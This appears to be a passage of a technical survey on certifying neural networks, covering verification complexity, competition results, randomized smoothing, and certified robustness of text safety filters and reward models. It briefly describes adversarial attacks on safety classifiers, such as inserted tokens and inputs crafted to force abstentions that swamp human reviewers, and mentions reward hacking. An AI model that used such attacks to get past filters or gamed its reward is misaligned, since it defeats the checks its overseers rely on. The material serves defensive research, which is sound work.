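Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result Brau and colleagues credit to Katz and co-workers. We can easily check a proposed counterexample by running the network. We can show that finding one is hard in general by building a network that encodes a logic puzzle.

The puzzle is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Represent true by 1 and false by 0. For the clause above, use the hidden unit

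**ReLU((1 − a) + b + (1 − c) − 2).**

The unit for each clause equals 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these units, so y₁ = 1 exactly when every clause is true. To rule out fractional inputs, let y₂ be the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

Proving that no input in the unit cube gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is equivalent to proving that the puzzle has no solution. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

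This is a worst-case limit and gives little information about a particular network. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them within the limit of about 100 seconds each.

The number of unstable units is often a better guide to how hard a network is to verify than the function it computes. Another set of problems in the competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. SuperSimple, which uses relaxation without splitting, proved 28 of the claims in this set, while the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 96.

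### What a timeout means

A timeout neither proves nor disproves the claim, so the user has to treat the input as uncertified. They can then allow more time, try a smaller ε, or send the case to a person.

Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two models is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe two image networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, with every colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

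| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The results show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. The wider network looks less robust, but if all the timed-out pictures were robust, its true figure would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the other.

Changing every colour value by 2/255 moves a picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 111/255. LipNeXt, with extra training data, certified 55.8% of pictures against any change within a slightly smaller distance, 108/255. The verifier certified ten percentage points more on CNN-7, but for a smaller set of changes and with far more computation.

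Many applications need a certified radius instead of an answer for one fixed ε. A program can find it by bisection, where each verifier call halves the interval between the largest ε proved and the smallest refuted. Ten calls narrow an interval from 0.1 to about 0.0001. If a call times out, the radius proved so far is still valid, but the true radius may be larger. Brau and colleagues consider even relaxed verification too slow for systems that must respond in close to real time. This matters for a filter that would need a new proof for every message.

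### What current tools can settle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 92%. SuperSimple settled 46%, mostly by finding counterexamples.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the sets. Times are the limit for each problem, averaged where limits may differ.

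| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time | Proved | Refuted | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
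| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The shares are not success rates for typical inputs. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude pictures whose robustness CROWN-style bounds could already prove. The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks because some of its problems change only one pixel. A huge network can be easy to verify when few of its units can change state, but the much smaller networks trained for certification remain hard. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of 60 problems from those networks, 36 of which were chosen because they had taken over 100 seconds or timed out.

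The collision-avoidance set had no such filter, so it shows more fairly what splitting adds. SuperSimple proved 54 of its claims and α,β-CROWN proved 139. The gap was similar on small classifiers that take sentence vectors as input (covered in a later section), where SuperSimple proved 161 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 418.

The networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts are the closest match to a reward model that reads sensors. They output a number, and some of the claims bound how far it can move when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when an input rises or falls. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. A feed-forward reward model for the robot arm, with 200 readings and about as many parameters as these networks, could probably be given local guarantees. Its problems would differ somewhat because all 200 readings could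 be wrong at once, though each by at most 0.01.

### Transformers

Attention is harder to relax than ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If x ranges over ±a and y over ±b, the tightest linear upper and lower bounds on xy are still ab above and below the true value at the centre. Doubling both ranges quadruples this gap. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, each with its own approximation error.

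Earlier verifiers for language models handled much smaller systems. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) lists POPQORN and Cert-RNN, which certify recurrent networks, and DeepT, which extended such methods to transformers.

Results on the competition's vision transformers show what the strongest general tools can do now. These models have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training, instead of layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims when every colour value could change by up to 1/255. A classifier or reward model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

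Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result needs caution because the competition can only catch a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample. The set's designers had already removed the pictures for which they could find one, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT did worse on the CIFAR-100 pictures, proving 35 claims to α,β-CROWN's 127.

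*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at a larger scale, applying a zonotope method to BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). For GPT-2, the claim is that the most likely next token stays the same when the text's embedding vectors change within a radius of around 0.002. That radius probably covers numerical noise but is far too small to cover a changed word.

The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor, and the evidence that this factor is large enough comes from sampling, so these results are not proofs in the sense used here. A smaller factor gave some false bounds. Raising it to 2.0 produced no violations in 450 checks, but lowered the headline share of inputs certified at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

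A box can also cover the vectors of every permitted substitute for a word, as the section on text explains. The same limits on model size and the width of the ranges apply there.

### From one input to every input

One way to get a global guarantee is to divide the domain into small boxes and prove a bound for each. Two inputs within ε of each other may fall into different boxes, so each proof has to compare scores in a box with scores in that box enlarged by ε on every side.

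For the score |x₁ + x₂|, with both inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1 per coordinate, the true score error is 0.2. With boxes of side 0.1, the highest score in a box can exceed the lowest score in the enlarged box by 0.4, so using 100 boxes proves η = 0.4. Boxes of side 0.01 reduce η to 0.22, but this requires 10,000 boxes.

Splitting the input ranges works when there are few inputs. One set of competition problems involves checking safety properties throughout the state space of a control system with two to six state variables. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve problems and refuted the other six. For the robot arm, halving each of the 200 axes once would produce 2^200 boxes, or about 10^60. Branch and bound can leave some axes unsplit, but there is no guarantee that it can leave enough of them unsplit.

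The alternative is to run two copies of the network on inputs x and x′, require the inputs to lie within ε of each other, and bound s(x) − s(x′). Computing a range for each copy and subtracting loses the correlation between the copies. For |x₁ + x₂| on the unit square, it gives [0, 2] minus [0, 2], or ±2, however small ε is. We can avoid this by carrying the difference between the copies through the network as a separate quantity. Since w is never negative on this square, p always passes on the full change in its input and q never changes. The difference in w is at most 0.2, so a single pass proves η = 0.2 without any boxes.

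Athavale and colleagues built a verifier, TwoSafe, on this idea. For an input between l and u, with midpoint c and half-width r, they write

**x = c + (r − ε/2)a + (ε/2)b and x′ = c + (r − ε/2)a + (ε/2)b′,**

where a, b and b′ each range from −1 to 1. The shared symbol a keeps the copies close together, while b and b′ let them differ by up to ε. They proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that this covers exactly the pairs it should. Simpler encodings either missed some pairs, which is unsound, or let the inputs leave the domain.

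Their method targets classifiers and uses a weaker form of global robustness. An earlier definition required that if x has a confident label, every neighbour must have the same label. The new definition requires only that no two neighbours have different confident labels. These definitions correspond to the wide and narrow "uncertain" bands described earlier. Suppose a two-class model is at least 75% confident when its raw score is above 1.1 or below −1.1. Scores for opposite confident labels are then at least 2.2 apart, so if neighbours' scores can differ by up to ε = 1.5, the model meets the new definition. It fails the earlier one because a score of 1.1 can fall to −0.4, which has the other label but little confidence. For a reward model, the bound on the difference between the two outputs would itself be the useful result.

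Athavale and colleagues report that previous verifiers for this kind of global property could handle 15 ReLU units. TwoSafe handles networks with 500 units in a layer, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. This is a large advance, but these networks are still much smaller than those local verifiers can handle, which have millions of parameters. Global verification is harder partly because it analyzes two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units. More importantly, far more units can switch between on and off over a whole domain than in a small box around one input, so there are more approximation errors to add up and more cases to split.

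## Certifying a score averaged over random noise

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and replaces the model's answer with the majority vote or the average over these copies. The resulting function changes slowly even where the original model changes abruptly. The proof of this doesn't depend on the model's weights or architecture, so it covers a transformer with billions of parameters as well as a small network. Smoothing only has to run the model, whereas bound propagation has to follow a range through every layer and needs separate bounds for each new kind of layer.

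Although the noise is random, the guarantee covers the worst-case change to the input, whereas the certificates of Zhou and colleagues cover only random changes.

### From noisy votes to a radius

Gaussian noise of size σ adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned such noise into a certificate. For a safety classifier with the labels "allow" and "block", their procedure is:

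1. Run the model on 100 noisy copies of the input and note the more common label.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit p for the label's true share of the votes. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is too high in at most 0.1% of runs.
4. If p is above 1/2, report the label with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

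Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Step 2 needs fresh copies because the most common label in a sample tends to be overrepresented there.

With σ = 0.5 and a true vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A finite sample gives a slightly smaller radius. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, p, the lower bound on the vote share, is about 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 0.63.

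The sample size also caps the certified radius. When all n copies agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted error probability. For α = 0.001, the cap is about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples and 3.8σ with 100,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples. The cap applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label, whose true radius is infinite.

### Why the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)

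Suppose we know only that a model answers "block" for a share p of the noisy copies of an input x. If x moves by δ, the noisy copies move with it and fall in a slightly different region. We want to know how far the share of "block" answers could fall in the worst case.

Suppose an adversary designs the model, subject to the known share p at x. To hurt the vote at x + δ, the adversary should answer "allow" at points that are much more likely under noise centered at x + δ than under noise centered at x. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst model therefore divides the space with a flat plane perpendicular to δ and answers "allow" for everything beyond it. This is an instance of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

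For the share at x to equal p, the plane must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the input moves towards it by ‖δ‖, the share of "block" is

**Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).**

This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the plane is 0.64 away. At worst, a move of 0.3 lowers the share to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 1/2.

The vote share alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a model with a flat decision boundary can have the same share and change its answer just beyond the radius. The certificate is exact for a linear classifier, since smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and the radius equals the distance to its boundary. A neural network's boundary is rarely the worst possible one, so its true radius may be much larger than the certified one.

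### A smoothed score changes slowly everywhere

For a score between 0 and 1, let ŝ(x) be the average of s over noisy copies of x. Then, whatever the base model s is,

**Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.**

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove this with the same worst-case model, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains the same lemma. The argument has three steps:

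1. Move x a tiny distance in some direction u. The rate at which ŝ changes is the average of s(x + σZ) · (Z · u), divided by σ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Among all scores with average p, the one that makes this rate largest is 1 where Z · u is largest and 0 elsewhere, with a flat plane between. Its rate is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution.
3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two gives 1/σ.

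An input error of ε can therefore move Φ⁻¹(ŝ) by at most ε/σ. Translated back into scores, the change is largest when the two scores lie at equal distances on either side of 0.5, which gives

**η = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.**

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the smoothed scores of any two inputs within 0.1 of each other differ by at most 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or about 0.08. Scores near the ends of the scale can change less, so a score of 0.98, for example, can fall only to 0.968.

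This guarantee is global and needs neither a compact domain nor a continuous model. The earlier score that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 had no global guarantee for any ε. Its smoothed version, Φ((x − 0.5)/σ), rises gradually. For σ = 0.5, it increases from 0.46 at x = 0.45 to 0.54 at x = 0.55, which is exactly the permitted change of 0.08.

The ordinary Lipschitz constant of ŝ is at most 0.40/σ, or 0.8 in this example, even if the base model is a transformer with no useful Lipschitz bound.

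For a filter that blocks smoothed scores above a threshold t, the certified radius is σ · |Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x)) − Φ⁻¹(t)|. With σ = 0.5, a smoothed score of 0.9 has a radius of 0.64 if t = 0.5 and 0.38 if t = 0.7.

The distance here is Euclidean, so the guarantee suits sensor readings or the vectors inside a language model. Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so methods for text usually delete or mask words at random instead, as the next section describes.

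### The error from sampling

Nobody can compute ŝ exactly for a neural network, so a deployed system reports an average over n noisy copies of the input. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, limits the error of this estimate to √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.06 with 1,000 copies and 0.006 with 100,000.

If the scores of the true and received inputs are each estimated from 100,000 noisy copies, the estimates differ by at most 0.08 + 0.006 + 0.006, or about 0.09, except with a probability of at most 0.2%. With 1,000 copies each, the bound is about 0.20, mostly because of sampling error. Using more copies shrinks the sampling error towards zero but doesn't change the 0.08.

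These probabilities assume that the system draws the noise after the input is fixed. If it reuses the same noise for every input, an attacker who knows the noise can look for an input on which those samples are misleading.

An attacker can also exploit the sampling. Cohen and colleagues note that a change smaller than the certified radius can still push the vote close to one half. The exact smoothed decision stays the same, but a finite sample is no longer enough to determine which label is ahead, so the system abstains. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, with σ = 0.25, their classifier abstained on 12% when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If every abstention goes to a human reviewer, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers by causing abstentions.

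### Reward scores without fixed limits

Many reward models end in a linear layer, so their scores have no upper or lower limit. One remedy is to clip the scores to a range from l to u before averaging. All the formulas then apply to (s − l)/(u − l), and the score error becomes u − l times as large. For rewards clipped to the range from −10 to 10, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, η is 20 × 0.08, or 1.6. This may exceed the typical difference between a good response and a mediocre one. A narrower range gives a smaller η, but clipping gives every reward above u the same score, and likewise every reward below l.

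Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the average by the median. Let h(x) be the median score over noisy copies of x. Their certificate guarantees that for every input within ε of x, the median lies between two percentiles of the noisy scores at x itself:

**Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).**

For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the limits on the median are the 42nd and 58th percentiles at x. To prove the upper limit, let y be the 58th percentile and divide the noisy copies into those that score at most y and those that score higher. At x, at least 58% score at most y. By the vote argument, at least half still do after any move of up to 0.1, so the new median is at most y. The lower limit follows in the same way.

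Suppose the noisy scores at x follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The median certificate then guarantees a score between 2.9 and 3.1 for every input within 0.1 of x. Clipping the scores to between −10 and 10 and averaging them guarantees only a score between about 1.5 and 4.4, because that bound ignores how tightly the noisy scores cluster. The median is also less sensitive to outliers. If one noisy copy in a hundred scores −1,000, the unclipped average falls by about 10 but the median hardly changes.

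The tradeoff is that the guarantee becomes local, because the gap between the two percentiles depends on x and could be very large at other inputs. Median smoothing also doesn't remove jumps. For example, it leaves the score that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 unchanged. Close to the step, the 42nd percentile is 0 and the 58th is 1, so the certified bounds correctly span the full range of the score.

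The program also has to estimate the percentiles from samples. It sorts the n noisy scores and picks two far enough apart that the true percentiles lie between them with the desired confidence. With 2,000 copies and 99.9% confidence on each side, it would use roughly the 39th and 61st percentiles of the sample instead of the 42nd and 58th.

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects in an image. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36, the certified range runs from about the 7th to the 93rd percentile of the noisy outputs, which is nearly their whole spread. Average precision, the standard accuracy measure for object detection, fell from 48.7% for the original detector to about 32% after smoothing, and certified average precision was only about 4%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall, the share of objects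 it finds, by just 1.1%. They take this as a sign that the certificate is far from tight, though a stronger attack might lower recall further.

Later work uses the same idea in settings closer to reward models. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies median smoothing to models that score image quality, and aims for a local bound on how far an additive change to the image can move the score. This score is a learned rating of how good something is, so it is about as close as the image literature comes to a reward. Cullen and colleagues list further extensions of certified defences to regression and reinforcement learning, some as recent as 2025.

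*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a certified radius to the reward model's weights instead of its input. Its training method compares each response's reward with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The radius is the smallest change to the weights of the final linear layer that would move a response from above the average to below it, or the reverse. It equals the difference between the response's reward and the average reward, divided by the distance between the response's feature vector and the group's average feature vector. The formula is exact and needs no sampling. The radius measures how much a response's position above or below the average depends on the details of the reward model's training, but it gives no bound for a misread or reworded response.

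### What smoothing costs

The certificate applies only to ŝ or h and doesn't protect a filter that blocks messages by the raw score s, so the operator has to use the certified function in place of the original model. Smoothing also changes the scores, so the operator must choose the threshold again. In the step example, the original score at x = 0.55 is 1 and the smoothed score is 0.54.

More noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the score less informative. As σ grows without limit, ŝ tends to become nearly constant on the inputs that matter. For the robot-arm reward model, with a Euclidean input error of about 0.10, σ = 0.5 gives η = 0.08. But the readings run from 0 to 1, so this noise typically shifts the gripper's reported position by 400 mm out of 800. Reducing σ to 0.2 (160 mm) raises η to about 0.20, and reducing it to 0.05 (40 mm) raises η to 0.68, which is almost no guarantee.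 Smoothing is practical here only if the model can recover the movement from 100 very noisy time steps, for instance by averaging neighbouring ones.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet. The table gives the best noise level for each certified radius, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Euclidean radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
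| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 2019 result is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt certified in 2026, and its clean accuracy is also higher, at 57% against 41%. But LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one run of the network, while each certificate from Cohen and colleagues takes 100,000 runs and has an error probability of 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues also tested only 500 ImageNet images, so their percentages are uncertain by a few points.

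The base classifier has to work on noisy inputs, which ordinary training doesn't include. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures. Salman and colleagues also altered the training pictures to fool the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Altering the pictures to fool the base classifier instead, as standard adversarial training does, helped noticeably less.

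An operator who cannot retrain a model can put a denoiser, a separate network that removes most of the noise, in front of it. The proof still applies because the denoiser and the model together count as the base model. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the denoiser raised the smoothed detector's average precision from 9.5% to 32%.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies were enough. Computation could fall by a similar amount for a bounded score, since η is known in advance and the samples are needed only to estimate the score. An estimate within 0.05 at 99.9% confidence takes about 1,500 copies, and one within 0.01 takes 38,000. If reinforcement learning scored a million responses with 1,500 copies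 each, the reward model would have to run 1.5 billion times. Cullen and colleagues point out that the runs can all happen in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total number of runs. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still named the computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the two drawbacks that hold smoothing back.

### Many small changes at once

A Euclidean radius can allow only a small change per coordinate when many coordinates change together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for one token has 4,096 coordinates, so changing every coordinate by c moves the vector by c√4096, or 64c. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate at once, or up to 0.64 in a single coordinate. For 512 such vectors together, with about 2.1 million coordinates, the same radius covers changes of only about 0.0004 in every coordinate.

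Raising it to 0.1 for a single token's vector would require a radius of 6.4, which means σ = 5 at the same vote share of 0.9. A model is unlikely to keep that vote share when the noise is ten times as large.

Two results from 2020 show that changing the noise distribution can bring little improvement when a perturbation is measured by its largest change in any coordinate, although Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would suit other distances. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) analyzes noise drawn independently for each coordinate from one symmetric distribution. Its worst-case classifier depends only on the sum of all d coordinates. Noise of size σ in each coordinate partly cancels in this sum and contributes about σ√d, while an attacker who adds c to every coordinate shifts the sum by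 cd. The attack succeeds once cd is comparable to σ√d, so c only has to be about σ/√d.

For two labels and a vote share of 0.9, their bound on the radius per coordinate is 2.24σ/√d, compared with the 1.28σ/√d that Gaussian noise achieves. With σ = 0.5 and 4,096 coordinates, no noise of this kind can certify more than 0.0175, and Gaussian noise already certifies 0.01. Uniform noise does far worse, with a limit of about 0.0004. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the shape of the noise made almost no difference to the base classifier's accuracy at a given σ, so changing the shape doesn't allow a larger σ without losing accuracy either.

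The obstacle remains even when the noise can be dependent across coordinates. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution. The noise can protect every possible base classifier only if no classifier can reliably distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of a permitted neighbour. They prove that, for a fixed change per coordinate, this requires the noise variance in at least 99% of the coordinates to grow in proportion to d. Certifying a Euclidean radius and dividing it by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do.

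*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a theorem of Wu and colleagues that limits the certified Euclidean radius for any continuous noise symmetric about the origin. In d dimensions, the radius can be at most roughly 5/√d times the length of a typical noise vector. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so its limit is about 5σ in any number of dimensions. The limit shrinks as d grows only if the total length of the noise has to stay fixed.

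The severity of these limits depends on how much noise the input can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures tolerate more noise per pixel. Suppose we enlarge a picture from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 by replacing each pixel with a block of 16 identical ones. Averaging each block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large, and the Euclidean radius quadruples. Since √d also quadruples, the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Sensor readings taken many times a second have some of this redundancy. One would need to measure whether a language model's internal vectors have it.

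The impossibility results also assume that the vote share is the only thing known about the base model. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) collects votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case models and can prove a larger radius. Other methods first map the input to fewer dimensions. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists both approaches, but finds that researchers had analysed the dimension problem in depth and done little to solve it. Both approaches are consistent with the theorems, since each relies on structure in the model or the data that an arbitrary classifier need not have.

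## Certifying text against edits and word substitutions

For text, the input error is usually measured as a number of edits, r. A certified decision means that every text within r edits of the received text gets the same label, and a certified score means that every such text has a score within η of the received text's score.

Hamming distance counts only substitutions, so it compares texts of equal length. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, counts insertions and deletions too. Either can count characters, words or tokens, but these units are not interchangeable. One wrong character can make the tokenizer split a word differently and change several tokens, so a certified radius of three tokens may not cover three typing errors.

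Direction matters as well if the threat model allows only some kinds of edit. If an attacker can only insert words, the original text is a few deletions away from the received one. A certificate computed at the received text therefore has to cover deletions, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*

Checking every neighbour of a text quickly becomes infeasible as the number of allowed substitutions grows. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 100-token text has about 3 million neighbours at one substitution and about 2 × 10^30 at five.

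### Early methods

The first certificates for text, from 2019, used bound propagation, in which the verifier draws a box around the vectors of each word's permitted synonyms and passes the boxes through the network. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why this method did not extend to general edits. It requires a fixed number of words, which rules out insertions and deletions. And if any word may replace any other, the boxes together contain every text of that length, so the verifier can prove nothing useful.

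Later methods made many randomly changed copies of a text, classified each one, and took a majority vote. Some replaced words with random synonyms, and others masked random words. Masking damages the grammar, so one follow-up used a language model to fill the gaps, but this took more computation and sometimes changed the meaning. In 2023, a method based on random deletion extended certification to insertions and deletions.

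An erase-and-check filter, which needs no random sampling, runs a safety classifier on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If the classifier flags a harmful prompt and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it, one of the erased versions is the original prompt, so the filter still blocks the altered prompt. When the attacker can add tokens only at the end, d = 20 requires 21 checks. When the added tokens can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, even d = 3 requires 166,751 checks. The proof doesn't cover substitutions, and the filter blocks a harmless prompt if the classifier flags any of its erased versions.

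### Voting over random subsets

Suppose a text has N tokens. We keep k of them at random, hide the rest, and run the base classifier on what remains. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label over all such samples. To certify that label, we need to bound how much substituting r tokens can change the share of samples that receive each label.

1. Use the same random choice of positions for the original and the changed text. If the choice misses all r changed positions, the two samples are identical and get the same label.
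2. The share of choices that miss them is **ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)**, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
3. In the worst case, every other sample changes its vote. The winning label's share can then fall by at most 1 − ρ, and another label's share can rise by at most 1 − ρ.
4. The decision therefore holds if the gap between the top two shares exceeds **2(1 − ρ)**.

For N = 100 and k = 10, the requirements are as follows. The last column applies to a classifier with two labels.

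| Tokens changed | Untouched samples (ρ) | Gap needed | Vote share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 7 | 0.47 | 1.07 | impossible |

A gap cannot exceed 1, so no vote can certify robustness to seven changes. A tighter proof would not remove this limit, because seven changes can flip the decision for some base classifiers. Suppose one votes "allow" if it sees a particular word and "block" otherwise. If an attacker puts that word in seven positions, 53% of the samples contain it and the decision flips.

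Any certificate needs ρ above 1/2. When one token is changed and the method keeps k of N tokens, ρ is 1 − k/N, so a method that keeps at least half the tokens can't certify anything. Keeping 5 of 100 tokens allows certificates for up to 12 changed tokens, but the classifier must then classify the prompt from those five scattered tokens.

The same argument gives a global guarantee for scores. If we average a score between 0 and 1 over the samples, r substitutions change the average by at most η = 1 − ρ for any text of N tokens. In the example, η is 0.10 for one substitution and 0.42 for five. The bound could also apply to a reward model with scores clipped to a range, with η multiplied by the width of the range.

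In practice, a program estimates the vote from a finite sample and uses confidence limits, as in Gaussian smoothing, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

### Deleting tokens at a rate that depends on length

To cover insertions and deletions, the samples have to vary in length. Random deletion does this by removing each token independently with probability ψ. Suppose a share p of the samples votes "block". With ψ = 0.9, all of any five given tokens disappear with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which gives three conditions:

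- **Five insertions.** In 59% of cases the sample loses all the new tokens and looks like a sample of the original text. At least 0.59p of the samples still vote "block", so the decision holds if p is above 0.85.
- **Five deletions.** The same argument in reverse shows that the share voting "allow" can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.59. The decision holds if p is at least 0.71.
- **Five substitutions.** As with random subsets, "block" can lose up to 0.41 of the vote, so p must be above 0.91.

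A fixed deletion rate works better for some text lengths than others. At a rate of 0.9, a 20-token text keeps two tokens on average, while a 1,000-token text keeps 100, probably more than the classifier needs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate for longer texts. For example, if the rate stays at 0.9 up to 200 tokens and then rises so that about 20 tokens remain, a 1,000-token text loses 98% of its tokens, and the limit on certified substitutions increases from 6 to 34.

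The proof is harder because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length, which changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues consider the worst possible base classifier, which predicts the winning label on the samples that become rarest after the edit. Finding that classifier is a version of the knapsack problem, and solving it greedily gives a sound bound. For each number of edits r, the program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r.

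They tested this with the language model RoBERTa on Yelp and IMDB reviews, spam emails and unreliable news. Accuracy on unaltered texts was at most 2% lower than with fixed-rate deletion and masking, and the mean certified radius was more than 50% larger on average, with the largest gains for long texts. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that amounts to about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

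Spam detection is the closest of these tasks to safety filtering. Each email took 5,000 model runs, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it, which is a lot for a filter that must run on every message.

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to one run by weakening the guarantee. They replace the certificate with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on a single noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs pass the test even though an attacker has changed their label. In their ImageNet experiment, with this share set to 5%, the test approved 56% of pictures, against 70% for ordinary smoothing, and took one run instead of 1,950, plus 50 to choose the label. Because the guarantee is an average over attacks on inputs that resemble the held-out ones,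 it may not protect a safety filter against someone who deliberately picks unusual prompts.

### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

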